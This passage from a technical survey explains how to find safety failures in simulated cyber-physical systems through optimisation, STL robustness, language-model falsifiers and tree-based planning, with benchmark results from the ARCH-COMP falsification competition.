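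Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out elaborate harmful plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This seems too quick, because a plan needs a model that is right about only one course of events, while a guarantee needs one that is right, or at least cautious, about all of them. Their remaining reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where others can criticise them. This is harder to dismiss and is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong.

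Some safety requirements are also hard to specify. Engineers routinely write specifications for robots that must avoid collisions or drones that must stay in a given region, but it is harder to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases, and that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They suggest using simpler substitutes for such concepts, or training a neural network to learn the concept and including that network in the specification. With a learned concept, the proof is only as good as what the network learned.

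They expect progress in AI itself to improve the verifier, and there is some evidence for this. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 instances. Better verifiers would help with the complexity of the networks, but they would not resolve Dickson's objections, which concern the world model and its measurements.

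## Finding failures by optimisation

The simplest way to find a failure in simulation is random search, which draws disturbance trajectories at random until one of them fails. If one in a thousand fails, this takes about a thousand runs on average. If one in a billion fails, it takes about a billion, which is impractical. Random search also makes no use of near misses, because a run in which the car clears the pedestrian by a few centimetres counts the same as one in which it stops 20 metres short. Optimisation uses that difference to choose which trajectories to try next.

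### A cost for every run

A cost function gives each run a number that falls as the run gets more dangerous. Corso and colleagues write it as c(x) and choose a threshold ε so that the run satisfies the safety property exactly when c(x) ≥ ε. Falsification then becomes a minimisation:

minimise c(x) over all allowed x, and stop as soon as c(x) < ε

For collisions, a common cost function is the smallest separation during the run, with a threshold of 1 metre at the crossing. Any trajectory below the threshold is a counterexample, so the optimiser does not need to find the true minimum. But if the search ends above the threshold, a counterexample may still exist among the trajectories it did not test.

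The cost can also account for probability. For most-likely failure analysis, it can stay c(x) for safe runs and become −p(x) for failures. With ε = 0, every failure then has a lower cost than every safe run, and likelier failures have lower costs than less likely ones. The pedestrian's lunge would therefore have a lower cost than 50 consecutive sensor errors. Some testers add a penalty for road users who break traffic laws, because a crash caused by a driver on the wrong side of the road may reveal little about the system under test.

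### Robustness

Smallest separation works for one kind of accident. For any property written in STL, robustness provides a cost automatically, with a threshold of zero. A program calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards, by these rules:

- For a condition such as d > 1, robustness is the margin, d − 1.
- For "not φ", it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and χ", it is the smaller of the two values.
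- For "φ or χ", it is the larger of the two.
- For "always φ" over an interval, it is the smallest value of φ in the interval.
- For "eventually φ", it is the largest value of φ in the interval.

Suppose a simulation of the crossing records separations of 6.0, 3.2, 1.4 and 2.5 metres. The margins over 1 metre are 5.0, 2.2, 0.4 and 1.5. The 1-metre minimum applies throughout the run, so the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4. If the separation in another run falls to 0.7 metres, the robustness is −0.3 and the run is a failure.

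The rules also work on nested formulas. For example, the two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. When they are 400 feet apart horizontally and 300 vertically, "closer than 500" has robustness 100 and "closer than 100" has −200. The "and" takes the smaller value, −200, and the "not" turns it into 200, so the aircraft are safe. If the vertical separation is 80 feet, the values are 100 and 20, and the result is −20, so the requirement is violated.

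### Where robustness misleads the search

Because robustness is calculated from minima and maxima, a single moment usually determines its value for a whole run. Suppose the car passes one pedestrian at 1.4 metres and another at 1.6. A disturbance that cuts the second gap to 1.45 makes the run more dangerous but leaves the robustness at 0.4. If the second gap falls below 1.4, it alone determines the robustness. Researchers have proposed smooth approximations in which every moment has some influence. These mainly help grey-box testers, who can calculate gradients.

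Signals on different scales cause a worse problem. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of an annual competition between falsification tools. One of the competition's requirements for an automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4. A violation needs a slow engine and a fast car. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed. With an engine peak of 4,000 and a car peak of 30, these are 1,000 and 5. The optimiser receives 1,000, and would still receive it if the car reached 34. It will therefore slow the engine down regardless of the car's speed, which is likely to leave the car too slow to violate the requirement.

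Dividing each signal by its range helps, but the tester may not know the range in advance. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, picks one part of the formula to measure and treats the others only as true or false, so it doesn't need to compare the two numbers. It uses a tree search to find which choice leads to violations.

Robustness is least useful when changing the input doesn't change it. For example, another requirement for the transmission is that whenever it shifts into first gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. Because gears are whole numbers, nearly all safe runs have the same robustness, so the optimiser has nothing to guide its search. ATheNA, another tool in the competition, lets engineers add hints to the objective function, such as "press the brake hard". For the requirements on first and fourth gear, its developers gave robustness a weight of zero and used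 only such hints.

### Three kinds of optimiser

Simulated annealing changes one trajectory repeatedly. It simulates a modified trajectory x′ and always moves to it if the cost is lower. If the cost is higher, it moves with probability

exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x)))

so that it can climb out of a shallow dip. Suppose the current run has a cost of 0.4 and the new one 0.9. With β = 2, the search accepts the worse run 37 per cent of the time, and with β = 10, less than 1 per cent. The program usually raises β as it goes, so it explores at first and settles down later.

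Each modified trajectory must stay within the limits on the disturbances, such as how fast a pedestrian can accelerate. Hit-and-run steps guarantee this. The program picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, calculates how far it can go each way before some disturbance reaches its limit, and picks a random point within that range. One disturbance close to its limit can make the whole step tiny, so a later version chooses the distance separately for each disturbance.

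Simulated annealing needs only one number from the simulator for each trajectory. It suits fast simulators and objective functions with many shallow local minima. It is slow when each simulation takes a long time, because its steps must run in sequence, and it moves at random where the objective is flat. If the simulator is itself random, a score that is good by chance can also send the search in the wrong direction.

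Evolutionary search simulates a population of trajectories, keeps the most dangerous, then combines parts of them and adds random changes to produce the next generation. CMA-ES, a widely used method, draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the centre and reshapes the distribution to fit the most dangerous runs. If the most dangerous runs at the crossing combine an early lunge with an overestimated distance, the next generation will tend to vary the two together.

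These methods also need only one number per run, and a tester with many computers can simulate a whole generation at once. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the runs, so changing the cost function has no effect if the ranking stays the same. But it needs many simulations to estimate the shape of the distribution, and it has no ranking to use in a region where the cost function is flat. The population can also settle around one kind of failure, or around a local minimum that contains no failure.

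Bayesian optimisation is meant for simulators that take a lot of computation to run. After each run, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the objective value of any untried trajectory and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.5 ± 0.1 for one trajectory and 0.8 ± 0.6 for another, and a value below zero is a failure. The second trajectory is more likely to fail, despite its higher predicted value, because its chance of falling below zero is about 9 per cent, compared with less than one in a million for the first. A search for failures should therefore try the second trajectory next.

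A Gaussian process can allow for randomness in the simulator, and it makes good use of a few dozen runs. It works poorly when a trajectory consists of hundreds of numbers, because a few dozen runs leave nearly all of the space unexplored. The standard calculation also takes a thousand times as long with ten times as many runs. Most versions assume that similar trajectories have similar costs, which is false where a small change causes a gear change or triggers the brakes. Part-X, a method in the competition, handles such jumps by dividing the space into regions and fitting a separate model in each.

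### The length of the run

All three methods choose the entire disturbance trajectory before the simulation starts, so the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the run. At the crossing, a trajectory consists of 100 numbers. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible trajectories, and each extra step multiplies that total by 100. The optimiser also can't try several endings from a promising first half without simulating that half again. Methods that build a tree of states can, if the simulator supports it.

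The usual remedy is to describe the disturbances more coarsely. If the tester changes each disturbance only once a second, the disturbances during the crossing take 10 numbers to describe instead of 100, and there are 10¹⁰ trajectories instead of 10¹⁰⁰. In the competition's model of five cars in a line, a run lasts 100 seconds with a sample every hundredth of a second, so the throttle and brake of the leading car would take 20,000 numbers. One of the competition's two input formats allows a new value only every 5 seconds, which reduces this to 40.

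A coarse description of the inputs can exclude the disturbance that causes the failure, such as a sensor error that lasts 0.3 seconds. The way the input values are joined up also affects the search. On the requirement for first gear, random search found a failure in only one run of ten when the competitors could choose how to join the values. With inputs that jump from one constant value to the next, it found one in all ten runs, after 21 simulations on average. On the corresponding requirement for second gear, the jumps slowed random search from 4 simulations to 74. Corso and colleagues describe a version of simulated annealing that also searches over the number of input values, so the tester does not have to guess it.

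### Searching a learned copy

Another way to run fewer simulations is to do most of the searching on a surrogate, a model trained on some simulator runs to predict the results of others. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool that can use either of two surrogates.

One of the models FlexiFal uses is a ReLU network that predicts the system's state at any moment from the starting state and the inputs. FlexiFal applies tools that find counterexamples in neural networks, including verifiers such as Reluplex, and runs each counterexample in the real simulator. If the counterexample is due to an error in the network, FlexiFal excludes it and searches again. Training the network takes a lot of data and time. For the automatic transmission, it took 10 million data points and about four hours.

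The other surrogate is a decision tree, which takes much less computation to build. It predicts robustness by applying a series of tests to the inputs. At the crossing, one branch might contain all trajectories in which the pedestrian speeds up between one and two seconds after the start and the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 0.8 metres. FlexiFal finds a branch with negative predicted robustness, or the one closest to zero if none is negative, and simulates random trajectories from it. If none fails, it adds the results to its data and builds a new tree.

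FReaK uses techniques from formal verification to choose the next test. It learns a linear model of the system, which lets it calculate the model's reachable set and solve for the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness. It then runs that trajectory in the real simulator and, if the system doesn't fail, uses the result to improve the model.

### The competition results

Most tools in the competition build on S-TaLiRo or Breach. Both toolboxes take an executable model, a formula and a description of the allowed inputs, then calculate robustness and run an optimiser. ATheNA extends S-TaLiRo with its hints and uses simulated annealing. ARIsTEO uses S-TaLiRo to search a simple surrogate. Ψ-TaLiRo, a Python version of S-TaLiRo, entered with Bayesian optimisation. ForeSee uses Breach with CMA-ES. FlexiFal entered with its decision tree and uses Breach to calculate robustness.

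The test models include the automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the line of cars, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each team ran its own tool ten times per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers then checked many of the reported counterexamples with a separate program.

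The table shows some of the 2025 results for the fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of runs out of ten that found a failure, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs. A dash means that the team reported no result.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FlexiFal | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (406) | 5 (1,132) | – | 10 (4.5) |
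| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (6.9) | 10 (231) | 10 (15) | 10 (10) | 10 (78) | 10 (18) |
| With a slow engine, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (505) | 10 (337) | 10 (172) | 6 (782) | 10 (265) | 10 (17) |
| Magnet settles near its target | 10 (277) | 10 (96) | 10 (58) | 10 (115) | 10 (76) | – | 10 (37) |
| Gap between last two cars never exceeds 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (6.6) | 10 (81) | 10 (25) | 10 (18) | 10 (192) | 10 (3.0) |
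| Last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 (561) | 7 (477) | 1 (1,387) | – | 10 (1,350) |
| All four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 6 (397) | 10 (571) | 10 (146) | 10 (158) | 10 (244) | 10 (1,100) | 7 (1,724) |

Random search does surprisingly well. In the fixed format, it found a failure in all ten runs for 15 of the 29 requirements: nine of the ten for the transmission, one of the three for the fuel controller, the basic one for the magnet and four of the six for the line of cars. For nine of these 15, it needed fewer than 50 simulations on average. Success on such a requirement is therefore weak evidence that a search method is effective.

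ATheNA needed more simulations than random search on 11 of those 15 requirements, despite its hand-written hints. Results for FlexiFal cover 13 of them, and it needed more simulations than random search on 11, probably because it has to run a batch of random simulations before it can build a tree. It does better on harder problems. For one fuel-control requirement, it always found a failure, after 170 simulations, while random search found none. ForeSee beat random search on all four requirements that mix engine speed with car speed, the problem it was designed for, but on only three of the other 11. FReaK beat random search on 12 of the 15, often by a factor of ten or more.

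Ψ-TaLiRo's results are harder to interpret. It samples 100 points before optimising, so its low averages may have little to do with Bayesian optimisation. It also had only 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, while the other tools had 1,500 for each requirement.

Small differences in the table are not meaningful, because with random search the standard deviation of the number of simulations is about equal to its mean. An average of 16 over ten runs therefore has a standard error of about 5. ATheNA's average for first gear fell from 231 in 2025 to 86 in 2026, with the same hints. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) again declares no winner. FReaK did not take part that year. CRLFal, a new entrant that uses reinforcement learning, found failures in all ten runs of every transmission requirement within 100 simulations.

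A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a system is safe. In 2025, with a free choice of input format, FReaK found a failure of the steam condenser's controller in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool with a reported result found none.

Part-X tries to make an unsuccessful search more informative by estimating what fraction of the input space fails. This fraction treats all inputs as equally likely, so it can differ from the failure probability. Bayesian methods that estimate the probability itself belong with the rare-failure methods. The results so far give reason to doubt Part-X's estimates. For the second-gear requirement in the fixed format, it found failures in all ten runs, yet its 95 per cent upper bound on the failing fraction was zero to the precision printed. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests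 that more than 1 per cent of the inputs fail.

### Language models as falsifiers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a language model. Unlike the optimisers above, a language model can use general knowledge, such as the fact that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. In each round, a program gives the model the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs and up to ten recent attempts. For each attempt, it includes the robustness, the output at several times and the moment that determined the robustness. The model then outputs one new set of inputs. For the transmission, this is seven throttle values and three brake values, which the simulator joins into smooth curves.

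One requirement limits the car's speed to 120 for the first 20 seconds. The speed peaks at 120.2 in that time with full throttle throughout and no braking, but at only 119.6 with full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards. The failures therefore lie in a tiny corner of a ten-dimensional space, and ten runs of random search, with up to 1,500 simulations each, found none. The language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, proposed a failing input on its first attempt in all ten runs.

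The study covered 21 requirements with the free input format. Its method ranked first on 14 of them against the 2025 entries, including two ties with FReaK, although it was limited to 100 simulations. On six, it found a failure at the first attempt in every run. It did better than random search on 14 of the 17 requirements for which random search results exist. The study's table lists random search as finding nothing on the other four, but nobody ran it on those, according to the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues.

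The language model found no violations of the requirements for first and fourth gear, because the robustness is flat. Random search found a few, but only after more than 900 simulations on average. The language model more clearly did worse than random search on the magnet, where it succeeded in one run of ten. Random search succeeded in all ten, with an average of 39 simulations, and would have succeeded about nine times in ten within the language model's limit of 100 simulations. The link between the magnet's target position and a violation is much less obvious than the link between throttle and speed.

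Much of the gain comes from the model's prior knowledge of cars. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the formula and the signal names, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and didn't manage it in one run of ten. With them, it needed 1.4 and succeeded in every run. A human tester would also start with full throttle and no brakes, and the study has no baseline that tries the extreme inputs first. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Even so, the method did well on some requirements where the answer isn't obvious. For the requirement on all four gaps between the cars, it found a failure in every run, after 9 simulations on average. FReaK, the best of the 2025 tools on that requirement, needed 111.

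A separate team entered the 2026 competition with GLLMPro, which uses the larger GPT-5 and the fixed input format. It also found a violation of the speed limit at the first attempt in all ten runs. On one of the car-following requirements, however, it succeeded in only seven runs, after an average of 251 simulations, while random search succeeded in all ten after an average of 37. Language models seem to be very good at guessing obvious failures but much less reliable when they have to search.

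They are also slow. In the tests on the transmission, each round with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average. This delay matters little when one simulation takes an hour, but a tester whose simulator finishes in a second could try about 80 random trajectories in the same time.

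## Finding failures by planning through the state space

An optimiser chooses a whole disturbance trajectory, runs it and gets back one number. A tester who can read the simulator's state at every step can instead use a planner to search for a path from the start state to any failure state, with the disturbances as the controls. In the crossing example, the controls are the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor error, and a failure state is any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 1 metre of each other.

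Planning lets the tester reuse the first part of a run. Some planners also need no cost function, which helps where robustness is a poor guide. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, ran CMA-ES 50 times on one requirement for the automatic transmission, and only 12 runs found a failure within 2,500 simulations. When they added a second condition that left the counterexample unchanged but altered the robustness, no run found a failure.

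### Growing a random tree

The best-known planner for this purpose is the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which comes from robotics. Each node of the tree is a state that the simulator has reached, and each branch is the disturbance that led there. Suppose the car starts 20 metres from the crossing at 11 metres per second, and the pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1 metre per second. After two ordinary steps of a tenth of a second, the tree has three nodes, with the car 20, 18.9 and 17.8 metres away and the pedestrian 3, 2.9 and 2.8 metres from its path. The next round goes as follows:

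1. The planner picks a random goal state, say with the car 8 metres away and the pedestrian 1 metre from its path.
2. It finds the node nearest to the goal state, here the one at 17.8 and 2.8 metres.
3. It picks some disturbances to try from that node, say ten random ones. It can't calculate the best one because the braking software is a black box.
4. It simulates each of them for one step and keeps the one that ends closest to the goal state.
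5. It adds the resulting state to the tree, together with the disturbance that produced it.

The planner then picks a new goal state and repeats the process until it adds a failure state to the tree. The disturbances along the path from the start to that state form the counterexample. The tree rarely reaches a goal state exactly, since the goal only sets the direction in which the tree grows.

Choosing goal states at random makes the tree grow into empty regions. Suppose a state is a single number from 0 to 10 and the tree has nodes at 1, 2 and 3. The node at 3 is nearest to every goal state above 2.5, so the planner extends it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the node at 2. Ernst and Fejlek call this the Voronoi bias, because the set of points nearest to a given node is called its Voronoi region.

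### Choosing the node and the goal

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance can pick the wrong node. Suppose the goal state has the car 15 metres from the crossing, and the tree has one node at 14.5 metres and another at 17.8. The first is nearer, but at that node the car has already passed the 15-metre mark and doesn't reverse, so no disturbance can take it to the goal state.

Corso and colleagues describe a remedy by Kim and colleagues (2005), which replaces distance with an estimate of travel time:

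time to goal = d / v

Here d is the distance to the goal state and v is the fastest rate at which any disturbance can reduce it. If no disturbance reduces it, the time is infinite. By this measure, the node at 17.8 metres is about a quarter of a second from the goal, while the time from the node at 14.5 metres is infinite. Calculating v exactly requires knowing the system's equations, so a black-box tester has to estimate it from simulations or general knowledge of how cars move.

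The planner can also get stuck on nodes at the edge of the reachable set. If many goal states have the pedestrian moving faster than anyone can run, the planner will keep choosing the node with the fastest pedestrian without adding new states to the tree. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty to a node's distance each time trying to extend it produces a state already in the tree.

It also helps to choose better goal states. One method, guided RRT, divides the state space into regions and samples more often from those that the tree covers poorly. Kim and colleagues instead draw goal states from a distribution centred near states with a low cost. They adjust its standard deviation σ according to the fraction β of recent expansions that succeeded:

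σ = (1 − β)(σ_max − σ_min) + σ_min

With limits of 1 and 5 metres, a success rate of 80 per cent gives a σ of 1.8 metres, and a rate of 10 per cent gives 4.6 metres. The planner therefore keeps sampling near a region where the tree is growing well and samples more widely when growth stalls. An expansion succeeds if the new state is closer to the goal state than the node it grew from. The inequality is reversed in Corso and colleagues' formula, which looks like a misprint because they describe the condition as growth toward the goal.

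Testers sometimes want particular kinds of failure. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tuncali and Fainekos, 2019) uses a cost function to guide the tree towards near misses and collisions that the car could almost have avoided. The method accepts a new node only if it differs enough from the existing ones and passes a cost-based test similar to the one in simulated annealing.

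When failures are rare, it may be easier to start from one and work backwards. A simulator can't run in reverse, but Corso and colleagues describe a method by Koschi and colleagues (2019) that doesn't require it to. The planner starts with a failure state, such as a collision at the crossing, and samples a random state that might come before it. It then looks for a disturbance that takes the sampled state towards the nearest node in the tree. The simulated step usually ends slightly off that node, so the planner moves the node to where the step ended and re-simulates the rest of the branch with the same disturbances. If the branch no longer ends in a collision, the planner discards it. The backward method takes more computation than the forward method but was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system. It works only if the tester can start the simulator in any chosen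 state.

### Routes that the tree blocks

A tree that reaches every state may still miss failures that depend on the path taken to a state. Ernst and Fejlek give the example of a signal y that starts at 0 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per second for 30 seconds. The requirement is that if y ever exceeds 6, it must never fall below −6 afterwards. The signal can violate this in as little as about 18 seconds by rising past 6 and then falling past −6.

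An RRT is very unlikely to find this failure. Early branches go straight up and straight down, and soon fill most of the states that y can reach. When the planner later samples a goal state near −6, the nearest node is on a branch that went straight down, so the planner extends that branch instead of one from the top. A tester could add a flag to the state to record whether y has exceeded 6, so that the two routes to −6 count as different states. But this builds the requirement into the search, and each further condition of this kind can double the number of states to explore.

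Ernst and Fejlek's solution keeps the Voronoi bias but applies it to complete runs. Their program stores every run, picks a random target feature and selects the run whose output is closest to it. It then changes that run's inputs at random and simulates the new version from start to finish.

### Joining short segments

Multiple shooting simulates many short segments from different states instead of growing one connected path, then looks for a chain of segments that leads from the start to a failure. Corso and colleagues describe a black-box version by Zutshi and colleagues (2014), which divides the state space into cells. The program samples a few states in a starting cell, simulates each one for a step with a random disturbance and records which cells they end up in. It repeats this from the new cells, so it explores only around states that the system seems able to reach. A shortest-path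 search then looks for a chain of cells that ends in a failure.

Such a chain may be impossible in practice, because segments that meet in the same cell need not meet at the same point. With 2-metre cells, one segment might end with the car 11.9 metres from the crossing and the next might start at 10.1, so the chain skips 1.8 metres. The program therefore simulates the whole chain from its starting state with the recorded disturbances. If this run ends in a failure, it is a counterexample. If not, the program makes the cells smaller and samples again, keeping only segments that lead into cells on the chains it has found.

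If the program finds no chain, it stops without proving that the system is safe. Like the over-approximations used in reachability analysis, the cells allow paths the system can't take. But the program tries only a few disturbances from each cell, so it can also miss paths the system can take, which a sound over-approximation would include.

### Extreme disturbances first

Las Vegas tree search builds a tree of disturbance trajectories instead of states. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) bases the method on the observation that simple inputs with extreme values often cause failures, or would with small changes. The search therefore starts with long segments in which each disturbance is at its minimum or maximum.

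At the crossing, the coarsest level could use segments that each last half the run. Two disturbances with two extreme values each give four possible segments, so a run of two segments has only 16 possible trajectories. The next level also allows one of the disturbances to take its middle value, and later levels allow values at quarters of the range, eighths and so on, usually with shorter segments. If there are six levels, the program at first chooses the coarsest about half the time and each finer level half as often as the one before. A level becomes less likely to be chosen as the program rules out its segments.

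After choosing a level, the program picks one of four options with equal probability. It can try a new segment, return to a random earlier one, return to the one with the lowest robustness so far, or return to the one that led to the lowest robustness after further segments. It can also stop a run early if the part already simulated settles whether the requirement holds. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, it needs to find a failure only once, so it does not keep statistics on how often each branch succeeds.

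Ernst and colleagues compared Las Vegas tree search with random search and CMA-ES on six requirements for the automatic transmission and one for the fuel controller. Each method had 50 attempts per requirement, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. Las Vegas tree search found a failure in all 350 attempts, CMA-ES in 296 and random search in 214. On the fuel controller, tree search needed an average of 3.9 simulations, while CMA-ES averaged 121 in the 41 attempts that succeeded. CMA-ES was clearly faster on a requirement about third gear, needing 13 simulations where tree search needed 33, but on the corresponding requirement for fourth gear it found a failure in only 6 of its 50 attempts.

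These results are due in large part to the choice of benchmarks. The program is likely to try full throttle with no braking among its first inputs, and this breaks the transmission's speed limit. But the method also did better than CMA-ES on a requirement that Ernst and colleagues had expected to favour CMA-ES, one that forces the tester to hold the speed between 50 and 60 for 20 seconds. If extreme disturbances are rare in the real world, the first failures this method finds will tend to be improbable.

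### Measuring coverage

When a search finds no failures, the tester needs a rule for when to stop. One kind of rule uses estimates of the failure probability. Another, introduced in RRT research, uses a measure of how well the tree's nodes fill the state space.

Suppose the state is just the pedestrian's position on a road 10 metres wide, and the tree has nodes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball, centred in the state space, that contains no nodes. On a line, it is the greatest distance from any position to its nearest node. Here it is 6 metres, because the far kerb is 6 metres from the node at 4. One empty corner can determine the dispersion of the whole tree, so Esposito and colleagues (2004) take an average over a grid, as Corso and colleagues report:

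coverage = 1 − (average of min(d_j, δ)) / δ

where δ is the grid spacing and d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest node. With grid points every 2 metres from 0 to 10, the capped distances are 1, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. Their average is 7/6, so coverage is 0.42.

Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the nodes are spread. For every box with one corner at the origin, the tester compares the box's share of the nodes with its share of the space, and the star discrepancy is the largest difference. The stretch from 0 to 4 metres contains all the nodes but only 40 per cent of the road, so the discrepancy is 0.6 and the coverage, which is 1 minus the discrepancy, is 0.4. If the four nodes were at 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 and 8.75 metres, coverage would be 0.63 by the first measure and 0.88 by the second. If any shape were allowed instead of only boxes, a shape made of tiny slivers around the nodes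 would contain every node and almost none of the space, so the discrepancy of any tree would be close to 1.

Both measures can stay low because some states are unreachable. If the pedestrian can get no further than 5 metres across in 5 seconds, even a tree that contained every reachable position would have a grid coverage of only 0.58, so it would never reach a threshold of 0.9. Esposito and colleagues therefore also measure growth, the increase in coverage per new node, and stop when it falls below a threshold. For conditions that stay fixed throughout a run, such as how slippery the road is, their planner grows a separate tree for each value and replaces a tree once its coverage is high enough or its growth is too low. However, slow growth can mean either that the tree has filled the reachable set or that the planner is stuck.

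High coverage doesn't prove safety either. A tree with nodes at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres has a coverage of 1 on the 2-metre grid but only 0.55 on a 1-metre grid. If the car fails only when the pedestrian is between 4.3 and 4.7 metres across, the tree misses the failure despite its full coverage on the coarser grid. Reachability analysis covers the positions in between because it computes with whole sets of states. To get a similar guarantee from individual simulations, the tester would have to know how much the outcome can change between neighbouring states, and black-box runs can't establish that.

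### The demands on the simulator

RRTs work best if the tester can save and restore the simulator's state at any node. Many simulators can't do this, so the planner has to replay the disturbances from the start. If the nodes are spread evenly over the 50 steps at the crossing, each new node takes about 25 steps of simulation. A tree of 1,000 nodes then takes 25,000 steps, the same as 500 complete runs, or ten times that if the planner tries ten disturbances for each node. Ernst and Fejlek conclude that replaying saves only about half the time of a full simulation, while the tester usually learns much less from a short extension than from a complete new run.

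Ernst and colleagues found that pausing and restarting Simulink, the simulator they used, could take longer than a whole run from the beginning. They therefore ran each trajectory to the end and stored its results in the tree.

Replay also requires the same disturbances to produce the same states every time. If another driver in the simulation makes random choices that the tester doesn't control, the replayed run may not reach the node the planner meant to extend. The tester can avoid this by fixing the random seeds, if the simulator allows it.

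Long runs require large trees. A 5-minute drive has 3,000 0.1-second steps, so the path to a failure near the end may pass through 3,000 nodes, and the planner will have added many more on other branches. Longer steps reduce the number of nodes, but they describe the disturbances more coarsely and so may exclude the failure.

### Planning over whole scenes

The layout of a scene can cause some failures without any disturbance during the run. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) look for such failures in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, using a method they introduced in a 2024 preprint. The method builds a tree in which each node is a complete simulated run, together with the layout that produced it and everything the car's sensor recorded. To extend a node, the planner moves some obstacles and simulates the car in the new layout.

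The planner can usually reuse the first part of the earlier run. If it moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car behaves exactly as before until its sensor detects the change. The planner finds that moment by comparing the old sensor readings with those the car would get from the same positions in the new layout, then simulates only the rest of the run. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier point in a run.

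Elimelech and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated car driving a winding track with three round obstacles. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered the car using images from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers looked for obstacle positions that made the car crash on tracks of three lengths, with 20 attempts per method on each. They counted the obstacle layouts each method tested and the control loops it simulated. A control loop is one cycle of reading the sensor and issuing a command.

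The experiments compared five versions of the planner against random layouts, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. In the RRT versions, the planner extended the run that came closest to a crash 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it generated a random layout and extended the run most similar to it. The full RRT simulated the random layout and compared both the obstacle positions and the car's path, while the simplified RRT compared only the obstacle positions. The table gives the average number of layouts tested, followed by the average number of control loops.

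| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 84 (3,009) | 182 (11,564) | 240 (21,726) |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 (3,457) | 193 (12,586) | 211 (19,357) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 123 (7,901) | 156 (14,411) |
| Tree, random node | 112 (3,354) | 133 (6,537) | 197 (12,673) |
| Tree, run closest to a crash | 78 (2,509) | 115 (5,503) | 143 (10,372) |
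| Simplified RRT | 57 (1,766) | 96 (4,703) | 110 (7,518) |
| Full RRT | 72 (2,397) | 88 (4,524) | 120 (8,250) |

On the long track, the simplified RRT used 65 per cent fewer simulated control loops than testing random layouts did. Most of the reduction came from testing fewer than half as many layouts. Reusing earlier runs also cut each test from about 91 loops to about 68. The full RRT's extra simulations roughly cancelled out any benefit from comparing the car's paths.

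Elimelech and colleagues say that the versions guided by closeness to a crash clearly outperformed Bayesian optimisation. The table supports this for the medium and long tracks, but on the short track only the simplified RRT did better, by just two layouts. Twenty attempts is also a small sample. If the number of tests varies as much as it does in random search, the difference between 110 and 156 layouts on the long track is little more than one standard error, although the difference in control loops is nearly two standard errors.

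The Bayesian optimiser may also have been at a disadvantage. It used its software package's default settings and treated the obstacles as numbered variables, so swapping two identical obstacles counted as a new layout. A version designed for this symmetry might have done better. The experiment also doesn't compare the new method with an RRT that varies disturbances during the run, because Elimelech and colleagues consider the two suited to different problems.

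## Finding failures by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that takes the current state and gives the next disturbance, whereas a planner searches for one complete path to a failure. At the crossing, the rule might speed the pedestrian up whenever the car is within 15 metres and hasn't started to brake. Corso and colleagues think policies may suit long runs better, because a policy doesn't have to represent every disturbance in the run. Policies also work when there is randomness that the tester doesn't control, but planners that need to replay a branch exactly don't. Many of the learning methods need only a simulator that can reset and step forward.

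### The most likely failure as a sum of rewards

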